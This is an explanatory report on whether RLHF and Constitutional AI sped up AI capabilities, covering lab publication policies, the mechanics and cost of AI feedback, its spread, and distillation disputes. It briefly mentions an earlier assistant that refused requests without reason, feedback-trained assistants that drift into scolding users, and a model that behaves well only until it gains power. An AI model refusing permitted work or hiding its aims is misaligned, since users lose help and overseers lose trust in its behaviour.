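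Another commenter thought that alignment research had done major harm by speeding up AI, but agreed with Nanda about newcomers. The commenter worried mainly about experienced people who had made real progress on general AI problems. The RLHF researchers of 2017 to 2022 were experienced and worked at leading labs, so Nanda's objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

### Keep results private by default

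The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first to study AI risk, adopted a much stricter policy in November 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Under a policy like this, OpenAI's alignment researchers could have built InstructGPT but would have needed a particular reason to describe the method to outsiders. They had one, since they wanted other developers to adopt it, but adoption was also how the method would speed up the industry.

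Keeping research private also prevents outsiders from correcting it or building on it. MIRI reported in December 2020 that its private research had made too little progress and that it was changing its strategy. The research might also have failed if MIRI had published it, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, made a broader case for caution in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano's defence of RLHF. Conjecture disputed his claim that others would soon have done the work anyway. It argued that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and that they faced little market pressure, so an idea that looked obvious to its inventors could have gone unused for some time. It added that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small gain now can have large consequences later.

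This argument about compounding is weaker than it looks. Suppose capabilities double every year and a paper makes AI 10% more capable overnight. The absolute gap between the old curve and the new one grows every year, but the gap in time stays the same:

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 2} \approx 0.14 \text{ years}$$

Every later milestone, including the first dangerous system, arrives about 50 days early. If someone else would have published the same idea a year later, the 50-day lead disappears once that paper would have come out. A small early gain causes a large acceleration only if it also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting money and competitors. Conjecture's argument therefore depends much more on the commercial effects of RLHF than on its direct effect on models.

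Conjecture also rejected the idea that researchers should use up an overhang to avoid a sudden jump later, because drawing out hidden abilities itself advances capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. By Conjecture's account, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for several years before it became widely known and labs began training models to use it. If this is right, an easy and valuable technique can stay obscure for years, which weakens the case for assuming that competitors would quickly have found RLHF.

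Conjecture's last argument is about the burden of proof. Researchers can win money and prestige by advancing capabilities, so they are likely to find reasons for doing it. Any group can act alone, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. And if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up. Conjecture concluded that the case for advancing capabilities "should be overwhelming", not just plausible. The RLHF papers fell far short of this standard. But the standard would also block a lot of useful work, because nobody can produce overwhelming evidence about the long-term effects of a new method.

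Some people who strongly opposed capabilities research made an exception for alignment research. *Request*, a LessWrong post, calls advancing AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asks people to stop. It addresses only those who do this deliberately for its own sake, not those whose alignment research advances capabilities as a regrettable side effect.

Keeping a method private might make sense even if it adds nothing to capabilities. The method might fix the problems everyone can see but fail on a model that behaves well only until it has power. Companies might then mistake it for a complete solution and build dangerous systems sooner. RLHF fits this description quite well. The usual reply is that researchers can publish the flaws along with the method, and that the most reckless companies will go ahead with or without a solution. Researchers who are unsure whether to publish can first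 show the work to five or twenty trusted people.

### Restrict research according to its purpose

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* sorted the company's research into three categories. It appeared on 8 March 2023, six days before Anthropic opened Claude to customers.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Stated limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI better at any kind of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms | Anthropic generally doesn't publish it |
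| Alignment capabilities | Train AI to be more helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate | None |
| Alignment science | Find out whether AI systems are really aligned and where the training methods fail | Interpretability, studies of how models generalise | None |

Anthropic said it held back capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also acknowledged that alignment capabilities research is often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". The stated limit therefore does not cover a method whose purpose is alignment, even if the method makes models more useful and attracts customers, and it clearly would not have covered InstructGPT.

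The first two categories are hard to separate. Work on better reinforcement learning algorithms counts as capabilities research, but RLHF, which uses such an algorithm, counts as alignment research. If an Anthropic researcher had found a way to make RLHF twice as efficient, the work could reasonably have been classed as either, but only the capabilities label would have discouraged publication.

Constitutional AI is another example of this problem. Elsewhere in *Core views*, Anthropic warned that AI could speed up AI research and make the transition to advanced systems "especially swift". It said this process was already beginning, and cited coding models and Constitutional AI, which reduced the company's dependence on human feedback. Yet Anthropic had already published Constitutional AI in December 2022, and the scheme did not restrict its publication.

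Anthropic knew that people disputed whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and argued that it was. Constitutional AI and AI-written tests of model behaviour could not have existed without RLHF. Models trained with RLHF could also help with alignment research, and evidence that alignment makes models more valuable might persuade other developers to invest in alignment.

These are reasons to do RLHF research, but only the last one clearly requires publishing it. Anthropic could have built Constitutional AI on private RLHF results and used better-behaved models in its own lab. Persuading other companies requires public evidence, though perhaps only evidence that the method works, not full instructions for reproducing it.

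The scheme also came after the main decisions. Anthropic published its large RLHF study in April 2022, eleven months before *Core views*. The categories describe and give a rationale for what the company had done, but they don't show that anyone applied such a test beforehand. Anthropic was more cautious about demonstrating its strongest model. In 2022 it published the methods behind Claude but kept the model itself for safety research.

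### Release in stages or leave out details

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in future, but that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Like Anthropic's scheme, this leaves plenty of room to publish work on RLHF, which OpenAI presented as safety research.

OpenAI first held back a prominent model in February 2019, when it announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, citing risks such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to reproduce. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no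 strong evidence of misuse.

Staged release gave OpenAI nine months to watch how people used the smaller GPT-2 models. It suits model weights because a developer can release a small model and see how people use it before deciding whether to release a larger one. A training method has no smaller version to release first, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw the InstructGPT recipe after publishing it.

Outside the labs, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing science and code probably does good in the short and medium term by spreading the benefits of AI. In the long term, he worried that if a leading developer shared everything, its rivals would stay so close that it couldn't pause to work on safety before building something dangerous without losing its lead. He was more favourable to sharing safety techniques, which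 every developer should want its rivals to use. His concern about close races and his case for sharing safety techniques both apply to RLHF, a safety technique that also helps rivals keep up.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing research that could be misused helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether defenders have a fix they can spread quickly. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps because a company can patch its software. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying this norm, because many harms from AI, such as persuasive fake text, have no simple patch.

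Their test doesn't fit RLHF well, because the worry was mostly that ordinary companies would use it as intended and move faster. The people best able to use RLHF for safety worked at the same few companies as those best able to use it for profit, and there was no patch for a race between those companies.

By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding much more than it had under staged release. In its GPT-4 technical report, it confirmed that it had used RLHF but gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. It cited competition and safety, and planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason for the time being.

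Even if the motive for secrecy was commercial, the policy may have reduced capability externalities by slowing competitors down. But it is a poor safety rule, because a company that withholds whatever gives it an advantage will also withhold safety methods that others need, and will publish dangerous methods when doing so doesn't hurt its business. For RLHF, the omission also came late, since OpenAI had described the basic method a year earlier.

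### Practice and opinion since 2024

Companies have since become more guarded about training methods. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it only outlined the reinforcement learning used to train the model. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, along with tougher internal review.

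A company that keeps a method secret can delay its spread only until another capable group works it out and shares it. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore gained only a short delay by keeping its method secret.

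Most alignment researchers seem to reject a strict rule against capability side effects. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 of them in 2024. Most disagreed with the statement that researchers should not do alignment work that has some chance of also advancing capabilities. The respondents were volunteers, and people who accept such side effects are more likely to stay in the field and answer surveys about it, so the survey may overstate how common this view is. The statement also covered only doing the research, so a researcher could reject it and still want the results kept private.

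## Publishing Constitutional AI and the spread of AI-generated feedback

In 2022, human judgement was one of the slowest and most expensive parts of RLHF. That December, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaced much of that human judgement with a model's. Anthropic's later publication categories did not restrict such work, because its purpose was alignment. But the method also made it cheaper to train assistants in general, and by 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese competitors of using Claude as the judge when training their own models.

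### From a bad answer to a training label

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using RLHF. Researchers give it a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. In the paper's main example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (Bai and colleagues made up the advice).

The researchers then ask the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. They keep the original question and the new answer, and delete the steps in between.

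Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, with one of 16 written principles chosen at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. In large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might show how the model reached its revisions.

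In the second stage, a feedback model compares answers in place of crowdworkers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. The feedback model, a separate model that has usually only been pretrained, then receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

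The feedback model doesn't have to write a verdict. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the researchers read off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to add up to one:

$$t_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two probabilities and $t_A$ is the training label. If the model puts 0.6 on (A), 0.2 on (B) and the rest on other text, $t_A$ is 0.75. A crowdworker's choice enters training as a 1 or a 0, but this label also records how confident the feedback model was. The reward model then learns by minimising a weighted version of the usual loss:

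$$L = -\,t_A \ln P(A \succ B) - (1 - t_A) \ln P(B \succ A)$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts a 75% preference for A. Under the logistic formula, that means a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, between the two scores. With a label of 1, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training on that pair alone would push the scores apart indefinitely. Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

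The researchers also let a feedback model reason step by step before choosing. The written reasoning usually committed to one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. To correct this, they clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limited the target score gap for any single comparison to about 0.4 points.

After that, the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

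### What people still supplied

In their abstract, Bai and colleagues accurately describe training a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", but people still did a lot of the work.

People wrote the principles, 16 for each stage, in a way the researchers admitted was fairly ad hoc. They also wrote the worked examples (called few-shot examples) that showed the models how to criticise, revise and compare, as well as 42,496 of the provocative prompts. A model generated the rest of the prompts by imitating ones like these.

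Constitutional AI still relied on people to judge helpfulness. Anthropic trained the final reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so humans supplied about 43% of the data. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions also depended on human judgement, because Anthropic had trained it with RLHF. In December 2022, a company with no human feedback couldn't have followed the whole method unless it could get a helpful model from someone else.

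### How the 52-billion-parameter models compared

Before training an assistant, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could judge answers. They took 221 comparisons from Anthropic's earlier work and wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step performed nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human choices. The researchers expected models with more than 52 billion parameters to be competitive with the reward model, which was useful information for any company that already had a model that large.

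The researchers then compared whole assistants by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. They converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo ratings. At 52 billion parameters, the assistants trained on AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback, and only slightly less helpful. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused requests without giving a reason, but the ones trained on AI feedback almost never did.

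Part of this win came from new test instructions, which told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that merely dodged the question. The human-feedback model had learned from older comparisons, collected under instructions that didn't mention dodging and probably rewarded it. So the test compared a method aimed at the new goal with a method trained on the old one. A fairer test would have used fresh human comparisons collected under the new instructions. But the mismatch also illustrates the method's practical advantage, since Anthropic could rewrite a few sentences when its goal changed instead of commissioning a new dataset.

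If training went on too long, the new assistants scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In its RLHF work, Anthropic had measured a drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. The same drift occurs when an AI provides the labels.

### What the researchers foresaw

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI. They wanted to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, which would matter more as models became more capable than the people judging them. They wanted an assistant that wasn't evasive. They wanted training goals that people could read, since nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels. And they wanted to reduce "iteration time" by avoiding the need to collect new labels whenever the objective changed.

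The last reason amounts to a capability externality, though the paper doesn't call it one, because anything that lets safety researchers try new objectives faster also lets product teams do so. The researchers came close to acknowledging this elsewhere in the paper. They expected the same techniques to change a model's writing style, tone or personality, and wrote that removing human feedback would "lower the barrier to experimentation". They presented this as a benefit for studying how models generalise.

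In their impact statement, Bai and colleagues conceded that their ideas "have a dual use", because each step from prompting to RLHF to Constitutional AI makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creator intends, even if those intentions are bad. They thought the first stage of Constitutional AI was especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning. They also warned that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have not "thoroughly tested and *observed*", with unexpected failures. As a benefit, they noted that fewer people would have to do the work of tricking models into writing vile things.

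This statement is better than those in most of the earlier papers, and its warning about observation was specific to the method. In RLHF, thousands of people read the model's answers while labelling them, and some notice problems that no one asked about, but AI labelling removes those readers.

Bai and colleagues considered a malicious developer and a careless one, but not an ordinary company that would use cheap feedback to build a better product sooner. They didn't discuss competitors or the pace of AI development. The omission is odd because several of the researchers had also worked on Anthropic's December 2021 paper, which warned that comparisons of training methods could help capabilities research.

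The paper also forecast that developers could train helpfulness without human labels too, "starting from only a pretrained LM and extensive prompting", but left this to future work. Anyone who took the forecast seriously had reason to expect AI feedback to spread well beyond harmlessness. In October 2023, Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, still found that adding human helpfulness data significantly improved performance. Other groups were by then training helpful assistants without collecting any human comparisons, but this didn't quite match the forecast, because most of them used judgements from a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

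Along with the paper, Anthropic posted the principles, worked examples, sample answers and test questions online. It had already released many of the provocative prompts and the human comparisons from its earlier research. It did not release the trained models. A reader in December 2022 therefore had nearly everything needed to reproduce the method except a model good enough to act as the judge.

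### What an AI label costs and how good it is

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback directly with human feedback. They credited Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with the first work on RLAIF, but noted that Bai's paper had not made this comparison. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model with each kind of label and asked people to judge the results.

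People preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a supervised fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two feedback models was statistically significant. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the baseline. They judged each answer on its own and were not told to penalise evasive answers, so the result avoids the main problem in Anthropic's test.

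Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% versus 79% on summaries, and 68% versus 76% on helpfulness). Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the quality of the assistant it will produce. Both methods also made summaries longer, which people tend to prefer. After correcting for length, the two methods' win rates over the baseline on summaries fell to 59% and 61%, though they stayed level with each other.

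Their cost estimate is simple enough to check. Each comparison took about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output (a token is a word or part of one), and the model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. At GPT-4's prices:

$$2 \times (830 \times \$0.00003 + 61 \times \$0.00006) \approx \$0.06$$

A human label from Google's annotation service would have cost about $0.67.

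Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues repeated the exercise three years later in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), using the cheap open models then available. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models in 2022.

| Estimate | Human comparison | AI comparison | Human cost divided by AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023, summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
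| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 | 67 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.010 | 127 |

The gap in the table understates how far the price of AI judgement fell, because the later figures also include the cost of writing the conversation and both answers, and the judge voted 32 times on each pair instead of twice. On summaries, the price of a single AI judgement fell from nearly three cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Constitutional AI introduced the substitution of AI feedback for human feedback, but most of this later saving came from cheaper models.

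Banerjee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback at equal budgets. A few hundred dollars of AI comparisons brought 7- and 8-billion-parameter models close to the best performance they would reach, while the same money bought too few human comparisons to make much difference. On helpfulness, human data matched AI data only at $13,000, and for one of the three models it never did. On summaries, it didn't match AI data at any budget they tried. Splitting the money between the two sources usually did worse than spending it all on the better one.

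An AI judge also scored these results, and it might favour models trained on another AI's feedback. It agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other, but the comparison covered only 50 examples per task. The price of a label also excludes the cost of building the model that produces it. In the experiment, a model that someone had already paid to fine-tune wrote the answers.

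Not every test favours AI labels. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reported that reward models trained only on synthetic data generally did worse than those trained on human data. It also found that a 7:1 mix of synthetic to real data could do worse than a more even one. The tests used human ratings, which gives human training data an advantage, but a developer who wants to please human customers may care about matching those ratings.

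At $1.30 each, human labels for all the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $240,000. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022 and could easily have afforded them. Using AI feedback mainly gave it more speed and control. A university group or start-up might not have been able to do the project at that price, so the savings probably did more to bring in new developers than to help the leading ones.

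### From one experiment to common practice

Academic groups adopted AI feedback first. In May 2023 Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford released AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which OpenAI's models stood in for human raters at about a fiftieth of the cost. The simulated raters matched the majority human choice about 65% of the time, roughly as often as an individual human did. To imitate the inconsistency of real raters, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They discussed Constitutional AI as related work but distinguished Anthropic's aim of improving a model from their own aim of simulating human experiments cheaply.

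UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in October 2023, supplied AI feedback on a large scale. They used a pool of 17 models to collect four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, then had GPT-4 grade the answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They also cited Constitutional AI. Anyone could download the grades, so developers no longer had to pay for judgements or run a model to produce them.

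Later that month Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each training run took a few hours on 16 graphics processors. Zephyr beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a popular test of conversation. The team took their approach from UltraFeedback, so any influence from Anthropic's paper was indirect. GPT-4 graded both the training data and the MT-Bench answers. Zephyr's score therefore shows that a small team could, with little compute, train a model to give answers that GPT-4 rated highly, but people may have rated the model lower.

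In January 2024 Yuan, Pang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, removed the outside judge by training Llama 2 70B to grade its own answers. They then trained it on the grades and repeated the process. Over three rounds, its win rate against a version of GPT-4 on another automatic test rose from about 10% to 20%. They described Constitutional AI as the source of RLAIF and presented their method as an advance on it, because their judge improved along with the model while Anthropic's reward model stayed fixed. People still contributed a few thousand example conversations and ratings at the start.

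The clearest adoption by a competitor came in December 2024, when DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it used "the constitutional AI approach" for questions with no checkable answer. The model voted on its own answers, and the votes served as feedback. DeepSeek reported that this significantly improved the model's results on subjective evaluations. It had taken a method for making assistants harmless and used it to make a product that people liked better, a use that Anthropic's impact statement left out.

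Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar system for Kimi K2 in July 2025. One copy of the model answered, and another compared the answers against written rubrics covering qualities such as clarity. Moonshot also kept training the second copy on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that this would improve its judgement on subjective questions too. The rubrics closely resemble Anthropic's written principles, though by 2025 Moonshot could have learned the idea from many other sources.

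A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, sometimes written for a single prompt. Lambert traces rubric-based rewards to the same tools that had made preference data cheap, and thinks they are mainly useful for extending reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answer. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues used very detailed rubrics. They had a model check many small statements about an answer, such as that it contained an apology or a judgemental remark. They objected that Constitutional AI's general instructions to choose the less harmful answer left too much to the judge's discretion.

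### How much of this to credit to the paper

Most of these papers cite Constitutional AI, and two name it as the origin of RLAIF or as the approach they used. These citations are good evidence that researchers read the paper but weaker evidence that they needed it, because a careful author cites the first paper on a topic even if the idea would have been obvious without it.

Other groups reached similar ideas at about the same time. In June 2022 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise their own answers, and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were very similar to the first stage of their own method. Wang, Kordi and colleagues posted *Self-Instruct* five days after *Constitutional AI* appeared, too soon for either group to have copied the other's paper. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 expanded 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions and was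 then trained on them. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-4 classifier had used written rubrics to supply extra reward during GPT-4's training, and compared the technique to earlier work from DeepMind.

*Self-Instruct* also led to the first wave of cheap imitation models. In March 2023 Stanford researchers adapted its method to make Alpaca, paying OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 example answers and spending less than $100 on training. Alpaca was trained on examples, without comparisons or a reward model, so Constitutional AI contributed little or nothing to it.

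The early open projects Alpaca, AlpacaFarm, UltraFeedback and Zephyr all relied on strong models from OpenAI for answers or judgements. *Constitutional AI* could show those researchers how to ask for a comparison, but a multiple-choice question is easy to invent and would have been useless to them without a capable judge. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) followed Anthropic's recipe with only a single 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model became more harmless but less helpful, and the final version showed signs of collapse, in which a model degrades by training on its own poor output.

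A strong outside model helps a great deal, but some evidence suggests it isn't always necessary. When Lee and colleagues replaced their large judge with one the same size as the model in training, people still preferred the result to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. The self-rewarding Llama also needed no stronger teacher. Developers with a decent model of their own could therefore benefit from the published method alone.

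The paper probably brought AI feedback forward by months rather than years. Its more distinctive contribution was evidence, from a company with a serious reputation in safety, that AI feedback could replace human feedback in a 52-billion-parameter model. That may have made other labs less hesitant to use it. The paper also gave them a cheap way to reduce harmful answers, which is a benefit if they would otherwise have skipped that work. Papers that used the method don't show how often that was the case, and DeepSeek mentioned the method in connection with subjective quality, not safety.

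If access to strong models mattered more than the method, the larger externality came from releasing those models to customers, which Anthropic began doing in March 2023.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Lee and colleagues pointed out that training a reward model on AI labels is also a kind of distillation, because the reward model learns the preferences of the model that produced the labels. If that model belongs to a competitor, AI feedback becomes a way of copying the competitor's post-training.

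Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. By its count, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. Most of the exchanges were meant to capture skills such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of them, but some of these had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which Anthropic described as using Claude as "a reward model for reinforcement learning".

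Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese companies and reported much larger numbers. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and 12 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Two other companies had used Claude as a judge. Xiaomi had it rate the quality of answers, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. In a separate project, Zhipu collected answers to hacking challenges from another American company's model and had Claude grade them. This arrangement is similar to UltraFeedback's, but UltraFeedback's creators published their data, while Zhipu, according to Anthropic, hid behind false accounts.

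Anthropic drew these conclusions from account details, payment patterns and other records that outsiders can't inspect, and it has a commercial interest in making the accusations. It is also asking for stricter export controls on chips, which would hurt the companies it accuses. But in September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar charges in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and alleged that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also mentioned DeepSeek's V3, the model whose report credits Constitutional AI.

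The Chinese government rejected the charges. ABC News's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu didn't immediately answer requests for comment. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Its response defends the practice more than it denies that it took place, and doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. In an earlier dispute over OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's researchers said in 2025 that R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the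 web.

In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it (quoted in Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of offenders.

The most useful independent assessment was Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in reply to the February post. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, but he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in these companies' abilities. He argued that it is hard to improve a model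 by training it on another model's outputs, and that such training sometimes makes it worse.

His estimate for DeepSeek now looks too low, because Anthropic later reported about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as it had for the whole February case. He also made a technical argument that has held up better. The best models depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own answers. Generating those answers is most of the cost, and a competitor's answers can't replace them.

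In reinforcement learning, the student model writes the answers and the judge only scores them, so a company could in principle use a competitor's model as the judge. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had run live training this way through scattered accounts. But a company could collect grades in advance and train its own reward model on them, as Bai and colleagues had done with grades from their feedback model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much such grades contributed to their models.

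Anthropic says it worries that copied models lose their safeguards. It reported that, in its own experiments, distilling a frontier model can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects. The 2022 impact statement had warned that developers would release models that few people had observed. Copying adds to that problem because the new developer can gain the abilities without repeating the original developer's tests.

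In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated from early evidence that its newest countermeasures reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. Such defences protect only Claude and do not affect the open-weight models that Banerjee and colleagues used as judges for about a cent a comparison.

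## How much human feedback improved the models

Competitors copied feedback training because it improved their models, but it may have given the models new abilities or only made their existing abilities easier to use.

Researchers can test whether the original model could already do a task by adding a few worked examples to its prompt and seeing whether it catches up with the feedback-trained model. They can also let a model try each problem many times and measure *pass@k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@100 is closer to a measure of what it can do at all.

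The main before-and-after measurements of RLHF date from 2022 to 2024 and cover models that are now obsolete. They are useful mainly for judging what the method did when researchers were arguing about its side effects.

### InstructGPT's better ratings and worse test scores

OpenAI's raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best prompt they found, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On the logistic scale that reward models use, those two hours of work cut the gap between the models roughly in half, from about 1.7 points to 0.9. Raters also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a version trained only on example answers, so reinforcement learning still added something that imitation didn't.

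Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prompt. The small model was much less able. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, compared with 79% for GPT-3, and 28 on translation from French, compared with 40. Raters preferred the small model because it did what they asked. Most of the test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT models, which gave it an advantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

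GPT-3 could fail to use an ability it had. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story prompts, in good French. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96% of its feedback data was in English. Feedback had also carried over to new material in OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, where a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts wrote news summaries that people rated above human-written ones, after the ratings were corrected for length.

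RLHF often made the large model worse on standard tests. The table shows scores for 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
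| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Drawing inferences (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

To limit the drop in scores, OpenAI mixed in eight pieces of pretraining text for every answer the reward model rated, which doubled the training time. Raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't work as well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times larger did not recover the lost scores.

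Mixing pretraining text into RLHF only partly reversed the losses. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the text raised it only to 15.2. The added text also makes the gains harder to interpret. RLHF alone lowered the HellaSwag score, and only the version with the added text beat GPT-3, so human feedback can't account for all of that improvement. The gain on RTE is more convincing because it appeared without the added text, but that test has only 277 questions.

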